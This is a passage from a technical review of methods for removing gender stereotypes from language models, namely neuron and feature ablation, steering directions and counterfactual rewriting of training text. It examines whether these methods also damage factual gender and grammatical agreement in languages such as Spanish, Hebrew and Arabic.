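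Sukumaran and colleagues' experiments with invented French nouns are consistent with this. They taught models a noun's gender with one kind of word and tested it with another. In one version, the models learned from the noun paired with the adjective *noir* or *noire* ("black"), then had to choose between *lequel* and *laquelle* ("which"). After a single example, an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, chose correctly about 94 percent of the time for both genders. Training changed only the word vectors, so the rest of the network must already have been able to use gender information from a new noun.

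In the other small model, a transformer like today's language models, learning a new noun also changed the vector for the article *le*, even when *le* didn't appear in the examples and the noun was feminine. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that this model may group nouns, articles and adjectives that often occur together instead of treating gender as a property of the noun. They leave open whether its gender category is abstract.

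The likely damage from an edit depends on which part of the model it changes. Erasing the stored gender of a few nouns would cause errors only with those nouns. Changing the weights that help produce *der* could affect other genders and cases in German. Ablating a shared feature could weaken agreement for many nouns in several languages, so an edit tested only in Spanish could cause errors in Russian or Hebrew.

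## Does ablating stereotype neurons also remove knowledge of factual gender?

Ablating stereotype neurons also impaired knowledge of factual gender in one large English test. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers in Llama-3.1-8B, and the model became less reliable about people whose gender the text states. Other English studies report separating stereotype from factual gender more cleanly, but their evidence is weaker than it first looks. Nobody seems to have removed stereotype features in a Romance, Slavic or Semitic language and then measured grammatical gender agreement.

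### "The nurse is nice, isn't"

GKnow is a set of English prompts that give a cue about gender and stop just before a word that shows gender. The cue can be a pronoun, an explicit word such as "woman", a name, a noun such as "sister", or a stereotyped word such as "nurse" or "nurturing". The missing word can also be any of these five kinds, and the benchmark covers the 20 combinations in which the cue and the missing word are of different kinds. The table shows five of these combinations, with the expected answer in bold.

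| Cue | Predicting a pronoun | Predicting a gender |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | – | She identifies as **female** |
| Noun with factual gender | The sister is nice, isn't **she** | The sister identifies as **female** |
| Stereotyped noun | The nurse is nice, isn't **she** | The nurse identifies as **female** |

A prompt counts as a stereotype prompt if its cue or its answer is a stereotyped word, and as factual otherwise. For a stereotype prompt, the "expected" answer is the stereotyped one, so a good edit should make it less likely. The full set has 91,490 prompts, of which Veloso and Schütze used 6,992. They focused on pronouns and gender words because the models gave very low probabilities to the other answers, such as a specific name.

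### A stereotype circuit that solves a factual task

A circuit is a part of a model that can do a task almost without the rest. To find one, Veloso and Schütze treat the model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward blocks joined by connections. They pair each prompt with one whose subject has the opposite gender and score every connection:

score ≈ (change in the sender's output between the prompts) × (slope of the error with respect to the receiver's input)

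They average the slope over five points between the two prompts. Then they add the highest-scoring connections to the circuit, 10,000 at a time, until it recovers at least 80 percent of the model's performance. Even a circuit of 100,000 connections is less than 7 percent of the model.

The next step was to run each circuit on the other tasks. In the table, 1 means the circuit did as well as the whole model. All four rows are about predicting a gender word.

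| Circuit found with | Tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped words | Pronouns | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pronouns | Stereotyped words | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Stereotyped words | Nouns like "sister" | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Nouns like "sister" | Stereotyped words | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In both models, the circuit for "The nurse identifies as" was therefore sufficient for "She identifies as", but not the reverse. This suggests that the stereotype task uses the components that handle factual gender, plus others.

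In Llama, the stereotype and pronoun circuits shared only 8 percent of their connections, but this doesn't show that they are separate. The measure divides the shared connections by all the connections in either circuit, so if a circuit of 10,000 connections lay entirely inside one of 100,000, the overlap would be just 10 percent. A small circuit inside a larger one would fit both the low overlap and the lopsided scores.

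### Zeroing 50 neurons

Veloso and Schütze then scored individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks by raising each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up how strongly the answer's probability responded. They ranked the neurons on prompts like "The nurse identifies as", where someone trying to remove a stereotype would probably start, and set the top 50 to zero.

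The table gives the results for Llama in percent. The neutral word is "they" or "person".

| Prompts | Expected word | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype, before | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 |
| Stereotype, after | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 |
| Factual, before | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Factual, after | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

Each row adds up to about 100, so these must be shares among the three words rather than raw probabilities.

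On stereotype prompts, the probability of the expected word fell 20.6 points, but the opposite-gender word also became less likely. Nearly all the lost probability went to the neutral word, which is a reasonable answer in English when the text doesn't state a gender. A Spanish model choosing between *el* and *la* usually has no neutral option, so the relevant measure there is the ratio between the two gendered words. By these averages, the stereotyped word was 2.3 times as likely as its opposite before the edit and 2.0 times as likely afterwards. On factual prompts, the ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5. By this measure, the edit weakened factual gender more than it weakened the stereotype.

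Olmo showed the same pattern at a smaller scale. The expected word lost 7.4 points on stereotype prompts and 7.3 on factual ones.

Ablating random neurons had practically no effect, so the damage comes from these particular neurons. Veloso and Schütze also tried neurons that ranked highly only for stereotype prompts. Ablating 50 of those raised the stereotyped answer by 0.3 points and changed none of the model's preferred answers. Most of the highest-ranked neurons also serve factual prompts, so the exclusive ones were probably minor contributors. Still, if the stereotype circuit contains anything the factual circuit lacks, this filter didn't isolate it.

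The method of ablation also matters. Setting the 50 Llama neurons to their average values instead of zero looks like a much better edit, because the factual answer lost only 3.3 points and the ratio on stereotype prompts still fell to 2.0. In Olmo, however, the same change gave far worse results, and the factual answer fell from 90.1 to 57.5 percent.

One smaller experiment comes close to testing grammar. After "The nurse is nice, isn't", English needs a pronoun that agrees with the subject. The researchers collected Olmo's ten most likely next words for each pronoun prompt with a stereotyped cue, and many of these prompts were of this kind. Ablating just five neurons cut the number of personal pronouns among those words from 308 to 130, while base forms of verbs rose from 232 to 344. The model was starting to lose the required part of speech as well as its gender.

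### Why a bias benchmark would call this a success

A researcher who tested only the stereotype prompts would miss the edit's effect on factual gender. The edit reduced the share of stereotype prompts in which Llama preferred the stereotyped word from 78.8 to 52.5 percent, which would look like a large improvement. But it also made the model's preferred answer wrong or neutral in about a tenth of the factual prompts, where it had previously been right every time.

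StereoSet, an older bias benchmark, has the same limitation. It offers a stereotyped ending, an anti-stereotyped one and an unrelated one for each sentence. In Llama, the probability of the stereotyped ending fell from 65.3 to 62.6 percent. The fall wasn't statistically significant, but a fall counts as an improvement on this benchmark.

DiFair, a 2023 benchmark by Zakizadeh and colleagues, was designed to detect this problem. It contains sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, some with a gender cue, such as a name or pronoun, and some without. Veloso and Schütze measured the gap between the most likely masculine and feminine words. An ideal edit would close the gap in the sentences without a cue and leave it unchanged in the others.

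| Gap in percentage points | Before | After 50 neurons | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no gender cue | 6.5 | 2.2 | 66% |
| Llama, gender cue | 45.6 | 15.3 | 66% |
| Olmo, no gender cue | 9.6 | 4.8 | 50% |
| Olmo, gender cue | 48.3 | 26.7 | 45% |

The edit removed about the same share of both gaps, so on this test it wasn't selective. The test is small, though, with 63 neutral sentences and 49 with a cue.

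All of these results are in English, and Veloso and Schütze leave open whether they carry over to languages with grammatical gender. A few of the neurons they describe in Llama suggest they could. One near the end of the model, found with English pronoun prompts, promotes "his" and "himself" along with Dutch *zijn* and Czech *jeho*, which also mean "his". Another promotes "him" along with German *ihn* and *ihm*. Both neurons suppress "he", so they may have as much to do with case as with gender. But ablating neurons chosen with English prompts could evidently change forms in other languages.

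### The case for separation

Attempts to keep factual gender are older than these models. Some early methods for word vectors exempted words like "mother" from the edit. In 2022, Limisiewicz and Mareček looked for separate components for factual gender and bias inside a contextual model. They defined factual gender as "a grammatical or semantic property" and bias as a correlation between a word and a gender. Their definition of factual gender works for English, but in Spanish it would cover both *mesa* ("table"), which is only grammatically feminine, and *reina* ("queen"), which refers to a woman. 2DAMA, the later method for translation models, kept only part of the factual signal. Limisiewicz and colleagues report that in German, protecting this signal more strongly left more of the stereotype in place.

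In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) make a stronger claim for separation. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and told it to write "Male" or "Female" after each one. Some lists contained first names, which the researchers had correct labels for, and others contained professions, which have no correct label. If an edit balances the labels for professions without changing those for names, gender stereotypes and knowledge of factual gender must be at least partly separable.

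They ablated sparse autoencoder features, 100 in each layer, and chose them in two main ways. Attribution picks the features that most affect the probability of the model's answer. Correlation picks those whose activity best tracks a label such as "Female". They then measured bias as

KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / R(c))

where P(c) is the share of a profession's answers with label c, and R(c) is the desired share, which is one half for each gender. The study's figures fit logarithms to base 2. On that scale, a profession scores 0 if its answers are evenly split and 1 if they are all the same.

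The best result for gender came from attribution features chosen on the name lists. Average bias across the professions fell 6.1 percent, from 0.686 to 0.644, and accuracy on names rose from 87.3 to 88.0 percent.

### Three professions out of 41

Shan and Mueller report that nearly all 41 professions kept the same score. The exceptions they name are "cook", which fell by 0.59, and "CEO" and "supervisor", which each fell by 0.54. Those three account for 0.041 of the average drop of 0.042.

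Each profession appeared eight times. If all eight answers are "Male" and one changes to "Female", the formula gives a drop of 0.54. If one of the eight was unusable and one of the other seven changes, it gives 0.59. The whole improvement may therefore come from about three changed answers out of 328. An edit that weak could easily leave knowledge of the names' gender intact even if the stereotype and factual gender signals are not separate.

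The set-up also partly protected the names from the ablation. The researchers ablated features only at the last token of each word in the model's answer, just before the label, so the model could presumably still read the same name in the list at the start of the prompt.

Their second test is more persuasive. Winogender has 720 English sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, and in 240 of them the pronoun goes against the usual gender of the occupation. Ablating attribution features chosen on professions raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6 to 79.6 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 78.5 to 81.4 percent, so accuracy on the other 480 fell by less than one point. The model relied less on stereotype and could still use the pronoun. However, all four ways of choosing features they tried gave nearly the same gain, including one that had slightly increased bias on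 the profession lists. Ablating random features would help show whether the choice mattered.

Ablating attribution features also raised perplexity on the gender-and-profession lists by 70.5 percent, although most of the labels remained usable. When the model had to give the label before the word instead of after it, the edits that reduced gender bias lowered accuracy on names.

### When removal increased the bias

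Shan and Mueller also asked the model what level of education each profession needs, and compared the answers with US labour statistics. Ablating attribution features raised the bias score by 75.5 percent, from 1.692 to 2.969. The model began answering "Bachelor" for almost every profession. For "counselor", its answers went from 75 percent "Master" to 86 percent "Bachelor". The researchers call this prior collapse, because the model defaults to the answer it would give most often anyway. Ablating correlation features, by contrast, lowered the score by 30.7 percent.

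The same thing could easily happen with gender in Spanish or Russian, where the model would fall back on the masculine. The main English test showed no sign of this, perhaps because the edit hardly changed any answers.

Gender bias and education bias were also connected. Ablating attribution features chosen for gender and profession lowered gender bias by 3.5 percent but raised education bias by 34 percent.

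### A direction that also erases "she"

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, edit a single direction instead of a set of features. They show a model a sentence, ask which gender it mentions and compute

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

for the next word. They treat sentences with s above 0.05 as female, those below −0.05 as male and the rest as neutral. Next, they subtract the average neutral activation from each of the others and average the results within each group, giving more weight to sentences with stronger scores. After scaling both averages to length one, they take the difference. That gives the direction v. The edit is

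x′ = x + λ(part of x along v)

Setting λ = −1 gives ordinary ablation, and setting λ = −2 reverses the reading, turning a female lean into an equally strong male one.

The bias score is the root mean square of s, and the edit lowered it in all eight models tested. The score fell from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. Using a direction computed as a plain difference between averages lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score only to 0.60.

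These numbers aren't evidence that factual gender survives, because the researchers replaced the explicit gender words in only half of the dataset. Suppose the other half all contain words like "she" or "woman". A perfect model would give s = 1 or −1 for those sentences and 0 for the rest, for a bias score of √0.5, or 0.71, which is worse than the score of any unedited model. A score of 0.02 over the whole set means a score of at most 0.03 on the explicit half, so Mistral-Nemo had almost stopped naming the gender of people whom the sentence called "she".

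Cyberey and colleagues don't claim to separate stereotypes from factual gender. Their definition of gender includes both explicit cues and stereotypes, so v is a semantic gender direction like the one Zhou and colleagues computed for Spanish. In the smallest model, ablating v (with an adjustment for the new kind of prompt) still narrowed most of the gaps between male and female names in the jobs the model assigned, such as "software engineer" and "nurse". But the job question, unlike many translations, doesn't require the model to keep track of anyone's gender.

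### What the selection prompts pick out

The disagreement between these studies comes largely from how they chose what to remove. Veloso and Schütze ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, so a neuron that only makes the word "female" more likely will rank highly, whatever the reason for the answer.

Their own overlap figures support this. In Llama, the top 100 neurons for predicting "she" from a stereotyped word included only 9 of the top 100 for predicting "female" from a stereotyped word. But stereotyped words and nouns like "sister" shared 70 of their top 100 neurons for predicting "she", and 57 for predicting "female". The ranking seems to depend more on which word the model is predicting than on whether the prediction comes from stereotype or fact. Stereotype and factual gender might be quite separate earlier in the model and still share the neurons that produce the final word.

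In Spanish, such a ranking would favour neurons that help to write *la*, which *mesa* needs as much as *enfermera* does.

The effect also depends on whether the edit targets a neuron, a sparse feature or a direction. Zeroing a neuron disables all of its functions. A sparse feature is narrower, but it depends on the autoencoder that produced it. A single direction captures whatever the example sentences used to find it had in common, which for Cyberey and colleagues included explicit gender words.

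The strength of the edit also matters. When Veloso and Schütze ablated only 10 neurons in Llama, the preferred answer changed in at least 5 percent of the stereotype prompts but only about 1 percent of the factual ones. Someone counting labels, as Shan and Mueller did, might have concluded that this edit spared factual gender. A fair comparison would edit neurons, features and directions in the same model, adjust each edit until the stereotype fell by the same amount, and then compare the loss of factual gender.

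### Spanish, without a test of agreement

Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (September 2026) came closest to a direct test in a gendered language. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, they ablated sparse features one at a time in three models and measured the change in bias in English, Spanish and Dutch for six kinds of stereotype, including gender, age and disability.

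With one autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, ablating features reduced bias in 62.5 percent of cases and increased it or left it unchanged in the rest. Only 18 percent of the features had similar effects in all three languages, meaning that the effect varied by less than half its average size. With a second autoencoder for the same model, this one trained on several languages, the average effect was almost exactly zero. Results about Llama's stereotype features may therefore apply only to the autoencoder used to find them.

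The researchers chose features by comparing activity on a stereotyped answer with activity on the alternative, for example "grandfather" and "grandson" in a question about who struggled with a phone. This comparison also picks up differences between the people themselves. Of the 38 gender features with an available description, 34 respond to pronouns, to words like "women" and "men", or to family words like "mother". Those descriptions sound much more like factual gender than stereotype.

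Tumurchuluun and colleagues scored only bias, so their results don't show whether Spanish articles and adjectives still agreed with their nouns. In a fairly small follow-up experiment, a researcher could ablate each of those 34 features in turn and run the Spanish sentences from the four-part test to see whether any drop in stereotyping came with wrong agreement or a loss of factual gender.

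## Does rewriting the training text avoid the problem?

Rewriting the training text avoids the need to locate the stereotype inside a trained model before removing it. Researchers add copies of sentences with men and women swapped, correct the grammatical agreement, and train the model on the expanded text. In four languages, models trained this way showed less stereotyping. But the rewriting introduces agreement errors, and its success is only weak evidence that stereotype and grammar can be separated inside a model that has already been trained.

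### Four steps from *ingeniero* to *ingeniera*

The technique is called counterfactual data augmentation. In English it can be as simple as copying a sentence and changing "he" to "she". In Spanish, the same approach breaks grammatical agreement. If a program replaces only the noun in *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("The German engineer is very skilled"), it produces *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto*, with a feminine noun but a masculine article and two masculine adjectives.

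Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, repair the rest of the sentence in four steps:

1. A parser works out which words depend on which, and software labels each word with its dictionary form and grammatical tags.
2. The program switches the gender tag of a noun for a person.
3. A Markov random field infers which other tags have to change.
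4. An inflection model turns each dictionary form and its new tag into a word.

A Markov random field scores a whole set of labels by multiplying scores for single labels and for linked pairs. Here the labels are the tags m, one per word, and the links come from the parse:

P(m) ∝ ∏ φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

The product runs over every word i and the word j it depends on. The score ψ is high when two tags fit together, given the words' parts of speech and the relation between them. The program learns ψ from ordinary parsed sentences, so it needs no examples of the same sentence in both genders. The score φ is α > 1 if a word keeps its old tag and 1 if it doesn't, which discourages unnecessary changes.

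Once *ingeniero* is feminine, *alemán* changes too if

ψ(feminine, feminine) > α · ψ(masculine, feminine)

Zmigrod and colleagues set log α to 1, so agreement has to score about 2.7 times higher than a mismatch to justify the change.

| Original word | Link in the parse | Gender after step 3 | New word |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El* | article of *ingeniero* | feminine | *La* |
| *ingeniero* | subject of *experto* | feminine (switched in step 2) | *ingeniera* |
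| *alemán* | adjective of *ingeniero* | feminine | *alemana* |
| *es* | verb "is", attached to *experto* | none | *es* |
| *muy* | adverb, attached to *experto* | none | *muy* |
| *experto* | main word of the sentence | feminine | *experta* |

### The words it fails to change

Native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand to provide correct answers. The sentences averaged 37 words, so they were much harder than the example above. The table gives the results in percent, excluding the noun that the program deliberately switched.

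| Measure | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tags that were right to change (precision) | 93 | 87 |
| Tags needing a change that got one (recall) | 74 | 62 |
| F1, combining the two | 82 | 73 |
| Correct word forms | 90 | 87 |

The last row overstates how well the method works. The published tag scores imply that only about one word in five needed a new tag, so a program that changed nothing would already get about 80 percent of the tags right. Recall is more informative because it covers only the words that should have changed. The method left about a quarter of these unchanged in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. It still did much better than a few hand-written agreement rules, which had F1 scores of 67 percent in Spanish and 55 percent in Hebrew.

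Some errors come from sentences with two nouns for one person. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"), changing *ingeniero* to *ingeniera* doesn't necessarily change *escritor*, because nouns joined by "and" can normally differ in gender and the method doesn't track which words refer to the same person. It also can't distinguish *alemán* meaning a German man from *alemán* meaning the German language, so it may rewrite a sentence that has no person in it.

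### How strong is the claim of no grammatical loss?

To test the effect on a model, Zmigrod and colleagues took a million Wikipedia sentences in each of Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. Between 7 percent (French) and 20 percent (Spanish and Hebrew) contained a suitable noun for a person. In each language, they trained three small language models: one on the original text, one on that text plus sentences made by simple word swapping, and one on that text plus their own rewritten sentences.

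The stereotype score is the log of a ratio, the probability of a sentence beginning *El ingeniero bueno* ("The good engineer", a man) divided by the probability of one beginning *La ingeniera buena* (a woman). The grammar score compares a correct phrase with one in which only the noun has the wrong gender, such as *El ingeniera bueno*. The table gives the log-probabilities for one set of phrases.

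| Phrase | Original text | Word swapping | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El ingeniero bueno* | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| *La ingeniera buena* | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| *El ingeniera bueno* (wrong) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |
| *La ingeniero buena* (wrong) | −33.2 | −32.8 | −33.6 |

Word swapping did serious damage. If the logarithms are natural, the model trained on swapped text found the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno* roughly 100 times as likely as the correct *La ingeniera buena*. The full method narrowed the gap between the two correct phrases from 3.7 to 2.0 and made both wrong phrases less likely. (For word swapping, the paper prints a stereotype score of 6.2, but its own phrase probabilities give about 3.8.)

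The full method reduced the stereotype score by an average factor of 2.5 over the four languages, with factors ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so the change in the odds depends on where they started. At the average factor, a score of 3.7, or odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of the man, would fall to 1.5, or between 4 and 5 to 1.

The score doesn't separate stereotype from a general preference for the masculine, since a model that favoured men equally in every profession would also score high. But the change in the engineer example was more useful than a shift towards the masculine, because the feminine phrase became more likely and the masculine one less likely with all four adjectives tested ("good", "bad", "smart" and "beautiful"). Zmigrod and colleagues also looked separately at Spanish nouns that mostly referred to men and those that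 mostly referred to women, and report a clear reduction.

The abstract claims that the method works "without any sacrifice to grammaticality", but the detailed results are weaker. Hebrew is an exception, and for the other languages the paper reports only that the method reduces grammaticality less than word swapping does and sometimes improves on the original text. The test is also narrow. It covers only an article, a noun and an adjective at the start of a sentence, always about a person. It leaves out verbs, which also mark gender in Hebrew, and inanimate nouns like *mesa*. One of the Spanish phrases presented as correct is wrong, since *El ingeniero mal* should be *El ingeniero malo*.

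### Two people in one Arabic sentence

Arabic makes the rewriting harder because one sentence can mark the gender of both speaker and listener. *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and colleagues, 2022) gives the example *saʿīda ḥaqqan bi-maʿrifatikunna yā sayyidāt* ("Really glad to know you, ladies"), spoken by a woman. If the speaker becomes a man, only *saʿīda* changes, to *saʿīd*. If the listeners become men, the attached pronoun *-kunna* ("you") changes to *-kum* and *sayyidāt* becomes *sāda* ("gentlemen"). Rewriting therefore requires identifying whom each gendered word, or part of a word, refers to.

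*The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* provides examples of such changes. Linguists labelled 58,035 subtitle sentences and rewrote those with a gendered first or second person. Adding the rewritten sentences gave a balanced set of 80,326, each with a version for every combination of male and female speaker and listener. Fewer than 10 percent of the words are gendered in this sense. About 97 percent of the rewritten words needed only a change of form, and the rest needed a different word, as when "my dad" becomes "my mom".

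Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022) used this corpus to build a three-part rewriter, described in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*. A classifier labels the gender of each word and of any attached pronoun. For words that don't match the requested genders, the rewriter looks for a replacement in the corpus, then tries a tool that generates Arabic word forms, and finally tries a small neural network. A language model then picks the most plausible of the resulting sentences.

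The rewriter scored 88.4 out of 100 on F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. In a separate check of 26,588 rewritten sentences, 5.5 percent contained an error, and about two-thirds of those errors came from misidentifying a word's gender. More sentences were faulty when the listener was a woman (480 with a male speaker and 448 with a female speaker) than when the listener was a man (268 and 279).

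The rewriter can also correct another system's output. On English–Arabic translations from Google Translate, it raised the BLEU score from 10.96 to 13.23 when the correct versions had a female speaker and listener, but only from 13.59 to 13.71 when both were men. The gap between the two cases therefore shrank from 2.6 points to 0.5.

*The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (Alhafni, Obeid and Habash, 2022) describes a web version that lets users choose the genders of the speaker and the listener. Google Translate rendered "I am a doctor and you are a nurse" with a male doctor and a female nurse, but the tool's users can choose any of the four gender combinations. Their choice supplies the genders that the English leaves out, but the translation model remains as stereotyped as before. The tool doesn't rewrite words that refer to a third person, so it wouldn't help with "The nurse is tired".

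Five teams in the shared task used newer pretrained models, but the best of them scored 75.4, against 87.8 for the existing rewriter. Much of the difference came from punctuation, which several systems changed while regenerating whole sentences. When the organisers ignored punctuation, one team's score rose from 55.5 to 87.0, close to the rewriter's 87.7. A program that rewrites whole sentences can get the gender right and still introduce unrelated changes into the training text.

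Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor ran another 800,000 subtitle sentences through their rewriter and trained parts of the rewriter on the output, which raised its score by only 0.25 points. They also trained an existing Arabic language model further on the balanced corpus, but used that model only to rank candidate sentences. They tested only the quality of the rewriting, so their work shows that accurate rewriting is possible in a Semitic language, but not that it reduces stereotype.

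### Language models as rewriters

Some researchers still rewrite text with simple word lists. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, swapped 193 pairs of gendered words in Maltese text. In a sample of 200 rewritten sentences, 25.5 percent had grammatical errors. Training BERTu, a Maltese language model, on the rewritten text still lowered its score on the CrowS-Pairs bias test from 55.4 to 49.2, where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences. Galea and Borg did not test the model on grammatical agreement, so its grammar could easily have worsened as its bias score improved.

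A language model can replace the parser, tag model and inflection model with a single prompt. *Gender Swapping as a Data Augmentation Technique* (Nahurna and Romanyshyn, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite Ukrainian sentences containing job titles, 83 percent of which were masculine and 4 percent feminine. Turning a male doctor on duty into a woman, for example, means changing *čerhovyj likar* to *čerhova likarka* and the past-tense verb *poinformuvav* ("informed") to *poinformuvala*. Native speakers accepted 58.5 percent of the rewritten sentences as they were, corrected 37.6 percent and discarded the rest. The errors included broken agreement, feminine job titles that don't exist and needless changes to names.

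GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do better. *YallaMorph* (2026) offers one way to check this in Arabic. It gives seven language models, including GPT-5.4, a word's dictionary form and a list of grammatical properties, and asks for the matching form. But better grammar wouldn't solve every problem. Nahurna and Romanyshyn warn that swapping genders can create false statements about public figures, and training on those statements would teach a model the wrong gender for those people.

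Their balanced text also had mixed effects when they used it to train a program that finds names and job titles. The share of feminine job titles the program found rose from 69 to 80 percent, but the share of masculine ones fell from 64 to 59 percent.

The largest experiment is reported in *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025). Bansal, Joshi and colleagues at Microsoft used GPT-4 to rewrite translations of two million English utterances to match the speaker's gender. They instructed it to make as few changes as possible and to leave other people's gender unchanged. In Italian, a woman's *mi sono sentito bene* ("I felt good") becomes *mi sono sentita bene*. They then trained an existing speech translation model further on a mixture of rewritten and ordinary text.

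| Gendered words translated correctly (%) | Spanish before | Spanish after | Italian before | Italian after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female speakers | 10.1 | 87.1 | 8.8 | 84.7 |
| Male speakers | 98.6 | 96.9 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| People whose gender the English text states | 80.5 | 82.1 | 77.1 | 80.2 |

The gain for women came with little loss for men, and accuracy on gender stated in the text rose slightly. But the model now infers the speaker's gender from their voice, which can be wrong for transgender people and children, so Bansal and colleagues trained another version that lets users set the gender. Neither version is a test of stereotype itself, because the original model's main fault was using the masculine for almost everyone.

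A fix that works in one language may not work in another. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) cites earlier work in which further training on English text increased a multilingual model's bias in French and German. In *Linguistic Knowledge-Infused Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Garcia Estrada, Mash and colleagues train models to identify the people in a sentence and the cues to their gender before translating it into Spanish or Catalan.

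### What retraining can show about editing

Rewriting the training text reduces the correlation between grammatical gender and stereotype that makes erasure difficult. In the earlier example of 100 Spanish job titles, *enfermera* and *ingeniero* appear 40 times each, and *enfermero* and *ingeniera* 10 times each. Adding a correctly rewritten copy of every sentence brings all four forms to 50, so the correlation falls from 0.6 to zero. The model then learns from balanced text, whereas a crossed sample balances only the data used to fit a LEACE edit. The rewritten text also keeps correct agreement, unlike the neutralised text that Gonen and colleagues used.

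A retrained model that stereotypes less and still writes *la ingeniera alemana* would show that correct agreement doesn't require the stereotype. Removing the stereotype from the original model might still be impossible, because training can adjust every weight, while an edit has to work with representations the model has already formed. The original and retrained models might store gender quite differently, and Zmigrod and colleagues compared only their output probabilities.

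The retrained model also wouldn't necessarily separate semantic gender from grammatical gender any better. Rewriting changes sentences about people but not phrases like *la mesa blanca* ("the white table"), so words for women and feminine nouns for things still appear with the same articles and adjectives. The model would treat engineers more evenly because its training text did, but its semantic and grammatical directions could overlap as much as before.

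Failure would be just as hard to interpret, because the grammatical loss in Hebrew may come from the many words that the rewriting method failed to change, rather than from a conflict between grammar and stereotype inside the model.

A direct comparison would be to ablate the stereotype by the same amount in a model trained on the original text and a model trained on the rewritten text. If gender agreement in *la enfermera está cansada* were damaged less in the second model, the correlation in the training text would be a likely cause of the damage. If both models lost agreement equally, the cause would more probably be the endings shared by words for people and words for things.

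The Microsoft result is closer to editing because Bansal and colleagues started with a trained model. It shows that such a model can learn to follow a new cue without losing much accuracy elsewhere. But further training may add a route from the voice to the ending that overrides the old masculine default without removing it. The training also took two million rewritten examples.
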